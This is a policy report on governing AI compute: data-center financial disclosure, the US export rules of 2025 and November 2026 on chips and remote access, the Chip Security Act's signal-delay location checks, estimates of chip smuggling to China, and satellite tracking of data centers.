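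Counting only one stage of the chain avoids the problem. Construction and equipment costs are best for measuring investment, and each company's own obligations are best for judging whether it can pay. InvestmentNews' *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds* (2026) mentions a $500 billion financing plan for Nvidia's customers. Neither measure works for an announcement like this, because it gives the money available and not the sites that anyone has agreed to build.

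### A standard form or the existing rules

A standard disclosure would have companies report the same facts for every large site: its location and megawatts, the start and length of each lease, the other parties, and the size and expiry of any guarantee. If every filing used the same identifier for a site, an analyst could see that the loan, the lease and the cloud contract in the example belonged to one project.

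Hyperion is one of the better-documented deals, but its disclosures still have gaps. Neither the note in Meta's accounts nor the 2025 announcement gives the campus's power capacity, and only the announcement names Blue Owl. Disclosing capacity in megawatts would let investors compare the price of different sites and check progress, provided companies separated planned capacity from capacity that already has power. The difference matters because a finished building waiting for a grid connection has no computing power to sell. Moody's *Power without delivery* warns that this difference may be increasingly hard to see in financial disclosures.

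The case for the existing rules rests on materiality, the principle that companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. On this view, the rules already work, since they led Meta to publish a maximum exposure much larger than its investment. The National Law Review's *AI Data Center Construction* (2026) argues that these projects make familiar accounting questions, such as leases and consolidation, more important without necessarily raising new ones. A fixed form could also overwhelm investors with detail about small sites and show competitors where a company plans to expand. The SEC is reviewing its disclosure rules to cut immaterial information, and a new mandatory form would go against that effort.

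Materiality works well for judging a single company but poorly for totaling figures across companies. Each company decides what is material and how to present it, and a lease that is material to a small cloud company may be too small for Meta to mention. A short table of each company's sites above, say, 100 MW would solve much of this problem without requiring details of smaller sites. Competitors would learn little from it, since outside estimates of the largest sites already exist.

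### What a safety regulator could learn

Financial filings can give a regulator early warning of a large site. Meta announced the Hyperion venture more than three years before its leases begin, and SB Energy's filings link OpenAI to specific buildings in Ohio. A company that lies to investors risks penalties and lawsuits, and auditors examine its annual accounts, so the information is probably more reliable than an ordinary press release. The filings also help show who controls a site. Blue Owl's funds own most of Hyperion, but Meta will use all of it, so a regulator that asked only for the majority owner would contact the wrong company.

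The filings are much less useful for measuring compute. Meta reports that its servers and network equipment originally cost $106 billion, but gives no breakdown by site or type of chip. A lease does not show whether the tenant will train models or run them for customers. Materiality is also the wrong test for this purpose, since a cluster large enough to train a frontier model could still be a minor expense for Amazon.

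Disclosure rules apply to companies that sell securities to the public, so privately held developers and foreign laboratories can stay outside the system entirely. That may change for some of them. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* gave November 19, 2026 as Anthropic's first day of public trading. As a listed company, Anthropic would have to report its material commitments to buy computing power, and a regulator could compare them with what its cloud providers report.

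## The US export rule of November 2026 on overseas data centers

A privately owned data center in Malaysia files no accounts with the SEC, but it probably runs on Nvidia chips, which US export controls cover wherever they go. Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center that rents more than a fairly small amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Suppliers must also keep records of who the data center's customers are. An earlier rule, which BIS never enforced, would have rationed chips by country.

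### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a license to send advanced chips to any country and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies in 18 favored countries would have had almost unrestricted access to chips, while those in China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes would have had none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, would each have had a quota. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the system to Allied rationing in the First World War.

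The quota was 790,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP) per country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That equals 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each, half the number a single cluster needed, at 16-bit precision, to be reportable under Biden's 2023 order. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances.

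Companies could get more chips if BIS approved their data centers. The approval program dated from October 2024. BIS reviewed an applicant's physical and computer security, and suppliers could then ship to it without a separate license each time, as Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* (2024) describes. In return, the operator had to report to BIS. The Diffusion Rule divided the program into two kinds of approval:

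- **National approval** gave a company its own allocation in a particular country. In its answers to common questions, BIS explained that these chips would not count against the country's quota. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that a company from a middle-group country could obtain more than six times that quota, or over 300,000 H100s.
- **Universal approval** let a company from a favored country build in many places. It had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. It could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the favored group.

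BIS wanted the owner of the chips to apply, although it recognized that other companies might own the building, guard it, run the computers or use them. BIS would therefore have had a good record of where approved companies kept their chips but a poorer one of who used them.

The US chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the rule covered mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. Some US allies also protested. Companies would have had to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month BIS announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The formal repeal came only in November 2026.

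### Renting chips instead of importing them

Older controls that stayed in force after May 2025 generally required a license to send advanced chips to China, or to a company in any country if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from data centers in other countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

This business was probably large. In January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. He also estimated that Malaysia was adding around 3 gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed much of it to Chinese companies.

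BIS first responded with warnings. In May 2025, it told suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a cloud company trained AI models for Chinese customers, because the models could serve weapons programs or military intelligence. This did little to restrict ordinary commercial training. In May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters should seek licenses to supply subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but it let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

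The November rule goes further, with the stated aim of preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). According to the BIS announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its drafting. The rule and the announcement both use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

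### When a supplier needs a license

The central provision is the new Section 744.24 of the export regulations. It applies to anyone who exports covered items, sends them on from another country or transfers them within a country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this supplier needs a license if:

1. the items are advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software or technology;
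2. they are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies from the listed countries;
3. the supplier knows this, which under the rule can include cases where it could not get an answer.

A company counts as coming from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The list consists of Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China.

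The threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759

The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750 chips. A cluster of 759 chips would fill 95 servers and draw about 1.1 megawatts with cooling. The rule states its limit in total processing performance (TPP), which avoids the 2023 order's ambiguity over bit length. At 16 bits, the 759 chips are less than 1% of the cluster that the order would have made reportable.

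A cluster of this size is useful but far smaller than those used to train frontier models. At 40% utilization, it would take about four months to do the estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of DeepSeek V3's main training run, and more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The US rule's threshold therefore also covers Chinese companies that rent chips for inference or for fairly small models. It applies to the capacity a customer can use, so a customer with 800 H100s exceeds it on the first day, while one with 700 stays below it even after a year of continuous training.

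It is less clear how the limit applies to several customers together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as applying to computing power provided to "a" company from a listed country, whereas other law firms write of "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from one data center, each would have access to 1.58 million TPP, well below the limit, but together they would have 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says companies should consider submitting comments on aggregation, among other points.

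The rule explicitly adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese customer with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites would have 12.6 million TPP and exceed the limit. An owner can't avoid the limit just by splitting a cluster between linked sites, as it could have under Biden's order. But a customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of two unrelated cloud companies, and the companies might not know about each other's rentals.

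### Indirect customers, and an exclusion for recommendations

The words "to or for" extend the rule beyond the company that signs the rental contract. According to the explanation BIS published with the rule, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A European developer could therefore create a licensing problem for the data center it rents from by selling a model to a client in Shanghai. Checking who owns the developer would not reveal the sale, so the data center would have to ask what its customers do with their models, which is far more intrusive.

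The rule excludes computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products in an online shop or videos in an app. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the supplier or data center must file a report with BIS to use this exclusion, which does not cover systems with generative models. Because the same chips can run both kinds of system, a report that a Chinese customer only ranks videos is hard to check without looking at the customer's workloads.

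Staying under 12,000,000 TPP does not always avoid a license. An older provision, Section 744.23, covers hardware shipped "for" a Chinese company, and BIS now maintains that this has always included cases where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. If a site with 600 H100s rents 400 to a Chinese company, the customer has only 6.3 million TPP but two-thirds of the site's computing power. BIS advises companies that read the older provision more narrowly to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals "significant but contestable", and suppliers have some reason to feel misled, because BIS published its interpretation only after they had shipped the chips.

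### Chips already installed and the 90-day transition

Export controls usually apply when something is shipped. Section 744.24 also applies when the use of an installed chip changes. For example, a data center in Brazil that has served only local customers needs BIS's permission to rent 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese company, even though no chip moves. Suppliers that ship without a license must tell the recipient about this requirement, which also applies to later owners.

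US export rules normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small amount of US content, under an allowance known as *de minimis*. That allowance does not apply here when a company knows that the chips will be put to a restricted use, so the company cannot avoid the rule by building them into a foreign product.

Data centers that already provided this much computing power to companies from the listed countries have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. Those without one must stop providing it or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until January 19, which would leave BIS less than a month to relax it before it affects existing contracts. BIS reviews applications case by case, so approval is possible, but operators cannot know in advance what would satisfy the agency.

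### Customer records and the presumption of knowledge

The rule requires suppliers to obtain records of a foreign data center's know-your-customer checks and to be able to give them to BIS, which has no general right to enter the data center and read its customer list. The records must include whether people or companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers.

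If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use, according to Holland & Knight and Katten. The National Law Review describes the refusal more mildly, as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Under either description, a data center that doesn't answer may not receive its chips, whereas a company that ignored the BIS survey proposed in 2024 would mainly have faced legal proceedings.

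This gives data centers a stronger incentive to answer than to answer truthfully. The supplier relies mainly on what the data center tells it, and the data center relies on what its customers say. A Chinese company could rent through a shell company whose registered owner lives elsewhere. The arrangement also gives chip suppliers sensitive information about their customers' business. A cloud company may not want to tell Nvidia, which has invested in competing cloud companies, who rents its machines. An independent auditor could reduce that problem by examining the customer list and certifying only the share used by companies from the listed countries, if BIS accepted the certificate.

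### Five new license countries and the monthly reports

Before November, suppliers already needed licenses to send these chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to China. This requirement has no minimum TPP and applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. When reviewing applications, BIS considers how effective the destination country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. The secretary of commerce can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

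Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if BIS receives monthly reports on the shipments. Each report is due on the first business day of the next month and gives:

- the companies involved and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product, its export classification, its TPP and the quantity;
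- the date of the transaction.

Law firms disagree about who must file. Katten says the US-headquartered recipients must, while Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on the exporter or other party making the transfer. Morrison Foerster's reading seems more likely, because the seller already has nearly all of these details on its invoice.

BIS can use these reports to calculate the total TPP of the chips that US companies send to each of the five countries. If a US cloud company shipped 10,000 H100s to Malaysia in March, the April report would show 158 million TPP. Unlike the cluster reports under Biden's order, the monthly reports identify the products. But they cover only shipments, so BIS would need some form of location check to learn whether the chips were still in Malaysia a year later.

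Sources also differ on whether the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is one of the new license destinations. Holland & Knight includes it, while the other firms name only the five. The explanation is probably a separate rule from July 2026, in which BIS moved the UAE into a more favorable country group but kept the license requirement for advanced chips. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists exceptions for UAE government agencies, eight US technology companies, and other businesses that BIS approves. The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42 have approval for 270 days, until about April 2027. The November rule therefore seems to carry over an existing requirement, and a supplier needs a license for any UAE recipient outside these exceptions.

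| | AI Diffusion Rule | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| License by destination | Worldwide | About 45 countries |
| Main quantity | 790,000,000 TPP for each middle-group country | 12,000,000 TPP of access for companies from listed countries |
| In H100s | About 50,000 | About 759 |
| Information on data centers | Approved operators report to BIS | Operators give customer records to suppliers |
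| Status | Never enforced, now repealed | In force |

The new rule partly addresses the industry's objection to the old one, because a data center in France with no customers linked to a listed country can buy any number of chips without a license. The chip supplier still has to establish that the data center has no such customers.

### Malaysia's own disclosure plan

In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their graphics processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The plan would give this information to the Malaysian government, which under the US rule receives information about its data centers only if a company or BIS chooses to share it.

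Chip imports and power are a sensible pair because each can help check the other. A site that declared imports of 20,000 H100s should draw about 28 megawatts when all the chips are busy. If it never drew more than 10 megawatts, the unused chips might be in storage, waiting for power or already in another country. An inspector could then visit, and a Malaysian agency can arrange that much more easily than an American one. The check would work less well at a site with many types of chip, and a data center could hide exports by running other equipment.

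Malaysian import totals could also be compared with BIS's license records and monthly reports. If US exports to Malaysia and declared Malaysian imports differed widely, both governments would have reason to investigate. Import and power data would not show who rents the chips, so the plan would not replace the customer records. It could still help Malaysia obtain licenses, since BIS considers a country's controls and cooperation.

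### Whether US license terms can serve as an international standard

The November rule already does some of what an international standard would do. It applies the same unit, TPP, and the same questions about ownership to data centers on every continent. It binds companies now, while a treaty could take years to negotiate. The rule is hard to avoid because Nvidia, a US company, sells most of the world's data center graphics processors. US jurisdiction also covers many chips made abroad with US technology, even after a foreign company puts them into its own servers.

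The penalties are also credible, because a data center that loses access to new US chips will fall behind its competitors within a few years. BIS has also announced that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with measures such as import restrictions and additions to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a license to receive US goods.

The rule has a firmer legal basis than the 2023 order, but it could still be disputed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 expressly lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. It is less clear whether renting out a chip that stays in its rack is a "transfer", so BIS treats the change in the chip's use as the controlled event. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access by statute (Li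 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would settle much of the dispute, but it lapses in January 2027 unless it has become law by then. Another House bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would give Congress a chance to block sales of the chips themselves to China.

Malaysia and Brazil did not consent to the rule's threshold, its list of countries or its exemption for US companies, and they have no vote on changes. Foreign data centers must reveal who owns their customers, but the United States discloses nothing about its own clusters in return. A government worried about American AI development would therefore learn nothing reassuring from the rule. The rule's main target is China, the country whose participation matters most to any agreement on compute.

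American policy also changes too often for others to plan around. A Malaysian company that began designing a data center in January 2025 expected a national quota, learned in May that there would be none, and found in November 2026 that its suppliers needed a license for every shipment. In a related rule, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates in September 2025, suspended the change that November, and has now prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

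In January 2026, by contrast, BIS eased its review of chip exports to China itself, for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100. Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to US customers, and requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. If US customers bought 100,000 of a chip, suppliers could seek licenses to send up to 50,000 to China, yet a data center in Thailand needs a license to rent 760 to a Chinese company. The two rules don't conflict in law, since both require licenses, but a foreign government would struggle to infer from them how much computing power the United States is willing to let Chinese companies have.

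Chinese chips also limit US leverage, because a data center that wants Chinese customers could buy Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's. BIS tried to discourage this in May 2025 with guidance warning that using Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules, because their design or production may have depended on US technology without permission. The November rule also requires a license when a foundry transfers certain advanced chips, to any destination, for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorized. That should make it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories and leave them more dependent on Chinese ones.

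The remaining US leverage depends on how many chips Huawei and other Chinese companies can make beyond domestic demand, and on how well those chips work in large clusters. Even modest exports would matter at the rule's threshold. If Chinese suppliers could export 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 130 data centers could offer 759 each, but the same supply would fill only one cluster of the size in Biden's order at 16-bit precision. US license terms would probably become ineffective for small rented clusters long before they did for clusters that can train frontier models.

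## The Chip Security Act and checks on where chips are

Export licenses and shipment reports record where a chip was supposed to go. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would require a way to check whether AI chips sold abroad have ended up in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Smugglers usually claim that chips are going to a permitted country, often in Southeast Asia, and then ship them on to China, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has an interest in the bill, but trade data fit its description. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion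 of exports. The gap is a sign of smuggling, but it can't be used to measure how much occurred, because two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best current estimate of the total through 2025: 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in China, and enough for six clusters at the threshold in Biden's order, measured at 16-bit precision. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The range is wide because the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

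Earlier evidence was weaker. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Sellers' reported stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

Some smuggled chips may have been used to train frontier models. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

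### What the bill would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered a full text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) covers products in the export-control categories for advanced AI chips, and computers that contain them, if the maker designed or marketed them for data centers. It leaves out ordinary processors and network switch chips. Like the November export rule, it covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. It does not apply to chips in the United States.

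Each product would need a "chip security mechanism". The text lists four kinds:

- **Site audits:** periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's approved location.
- **Company attestations:** periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary that keeps continuous control of them, or from another organization that Commerce considers reliable.
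- **Location signals:** a chip answers a "ping" from a trusted server, using secure software or firmware.
- **Other methods:** anything else that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a prohibited country.

Commerce chooses among them and can set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could require location signals in Malaysia, where diversion is a known problem, and accept an attestation from Microsoft for its own data center in Germany.

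Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report its preferred mechanisms to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to finish them. If the bill became law in late December 2026, chips would need a mechanism by late December 2027. The roughly three months between the proposed and final rules would be short for a technical standard that applies worldwide.

Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. This would amount to a registry of American AI chips abroad. But Commerce would not have to keep the record, which, like the export rule, would give other countries no information about American clusters.

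### From the 2025 bill to the 2026 versions

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a longer and looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House version and compares it with the original.

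| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification | Any mechanism that can reliably verify diversion | Same as March |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Required | Required | Commerce may require them |
| What triggers a report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | No confirmation that a chip is free of diversion, or evidence of tampering | Same as March |
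| Study of better mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adoption of those mechanisms | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, and calculates that better mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. Much of the loosening was already in the July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which gave Commerce a year and added audits and company certifications as options.

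The new reporting trigger is tougher on sellers whose chips stop responding. Under the 2025 text, such a seller could argue that it had no credible information about where the chips were. Under the 2026 versions, the missing confirmation is itself a reason to report, once the seller has had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. But the 2026 versions cover only diversion to prohibited destinations, while the 2025 text covered chips in any location other than the licensed one. If a customer moved its chips from Singapore to Thailand without permission, the seller would have had to report the move under the 2025 text but perhaps not under the 2026 versions.

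The 2025 bill also required Commerce to study ways to verify workloads, meaning what a chip computes. The June 2026 text drops that requirement and deals almost entirely with chip location.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

No signal can travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. The check works like this:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
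2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. A commentary in the Washington Examiner explains that the chip can use its hardware root of trust, a built-in security module, for this step.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key for that chip.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip's key produced it. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, and the signal has to go there and back:

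maximum distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers away. It is probably closer, because signing the number and detours in the cable take up part of the time. A cheater with a radio link could send signals at nearly the full speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second, so the strict limit is 1,500 kilometers.

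If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond answer rules out mainland China and Hainan even at the strict limit, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers away. The answer time does not show whether the chip is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. For a chip near the Chinese border, the server has to be close by and the answer much faster. A server 150 kilometers from the border could rule out China only if the answer took less than 1.5 milliseconds, or 1 millisecond at the strict limit.

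A cheater can add delay but cannot remove it, so they cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be next to a server in Singapore. But a slow answer proves very little. If an honest customer's internet traffic took a detour and the answer arrived after 50 milliseconds, the test would show only that the chip was within 5,000 kilometers of the server, a range that includes Beijing. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest answer, or several servers can test the same chip and compare results.

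Even a fast answer shows only that something holding the chip's key was nearby at that moment. If a smuggler extracted the key and put it in a small device near the server, the device could answer while the chip ran in China. The customer could move the chip the next day, so the checks have to be repeated. The test also does not identify who is renting the chip, which is why the November export rule relies on customer records.

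The method also does little about chips that smugglers already have, since they could block the software or keep the machines offline. For chips sold after the rule took effect, though, a failure to respond would be useful evidence, because the seller would know which chips had stopped responding and which customer had bought them.

### Prototypes and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, reports working prototypes on H100s and puts their accuracy at about 50 miles (80 kilometers). Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also mentions a demonstration on H100s. Neither gives results against a chip owner who tried to cheat. Accuracy of 50 miles would also require a nearby server and a chip that signs almost instantly, because light travels 80 kilometers of fiber and back in 0.8 milliseconds. If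 the server subtracts a typical signing delay, a device that signs faster might appear closer than it is.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets data center operators monitor their chips, including their physical location. A program on the server sends data about the chips to an online service. Customers could choose whether to use the software, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that this would limit its value against smugglers. According to Nvidia, the software can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Owners of the older H100s and H200s can use the monitoring without that confirmation.

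On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the software mandatory for neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The information is for US government audits, and the software covers over 100,000 chips so far, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That is a small share of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide through 2025, even if each covered chip is several times as fast as an H100. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also physically inspect chips after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

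### Whether the mandate is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor and former physicist, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia describing software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop."

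The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nvidia can very probably write the software, and since November 30 it has required some customers to run a version of it. But nobody has tested whether location checks would work across many countries' networks against owners who want to defeat them. Trade associations have asked for validation at global scale before any mandate. CAIS Action Fund replies that nobody can validate the system at that scale without deploying it. Under the bill, Commerce could get around this by starting with location signals in a few high-risk countries, comparing the results with site audits, and then deciding whether to expand.

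Commerce might not require location signals, since it could accept audits instead. Audits suit data centers that keep their machines off the internet. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which operators could prepare for, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, but operators would have to hide missing chips. An operator that had sold 500 chips to China would need to borrow replacements before a scheduled visit, and inspectors could detect these by checking serial numbers or having each chip sign a random number on the spot.

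Auditors would not need to check every chip. If a tenth of the chips at a large site were missing, a random sample of 50 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip 99.5% of the time. If only 1% were missing, the same sample would include one about 40% of the time. Surprise audits are therefore a good way to detect large diversions, and the text's fourth category seems broad enough for Commerce to require them.

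### Security flaws, customer trust and China

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers new ways into chips that governments and companies around the world depend on. CAIS Action Fund answers that the software could use existing secure channels, would not read the customer's data and would stay under the owner's control. Owner control helps security but weakens enforcement, because a dishonest owner will try to change the software. The security risk is also greater if many chips run the same code, since a single flaw would affect them all.

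The June text of the bill says that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require mechanisms such as kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. That wording leaves Commerce's other powers alone, so it is weaker than the ban on kill switches that CAIS Action Fund describes. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip and a check of the license before the chip could connect. Customers therefore have some reason to worry that location checks are a first step toward remote control.

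American companies could lose sales if buyers trust their chips less. The SIA has warned that rushing into unproven security features "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies", as quoted in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. In Townhall, former congressman Todd Tiahrt compares the bill to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers began to sell satellites without American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the law. Tiahrt points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from over 300,000 a year earlier.

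The satellite comparison applies more to the export bans in other pending bills than to a location check, which an honest customer can pass. The June text also lets Commerce waive the requirements without a new act of Congress, although the conditions are demanding. Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other export powers have not solved the problem of competing foreign chips. Supporters expect the checks to increase sales, because the government could allow larger exports to countries where it can see that chips have stayed where they were sent. Under the text, Commerce would make recommendations on this, but no country is guaranteed more chips.

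Beijing has repeatedly denounced the Chip Security Act and two related bills as attempts to weaponize trade and technology, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The act's location-check requirement would also cover chips sold legally to China, so a Chinese data center with licensed H200s might have to report its location to an American company. That would give Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei.

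### The bill in the annual defense act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Senate then included the measure in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

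On December 3, 2026, senators on the Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and the company's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defense package. People familiar with the negotiations told the reporter Maggie Eastland that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed and that it had undergone minimal changes, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and President Trump had to sign it.

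## Tracking data centers from public evidence

Researchers have used satellite images and public records to locate many of the largest AI data centers, without any law requiring owners to report them. Epoch AI publishes estimates for each site in an open database and explains its methods.

### Finding a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. The source often gives only the county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked through satellite images for recently cleared land. They found some likely buildings and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

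From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. An AI data center stands out by its combination of cooling units with large fans, rows of diesel backup generators, and a nearby substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when land clearing starts and roofs go on. To count fans, the researchers buy commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

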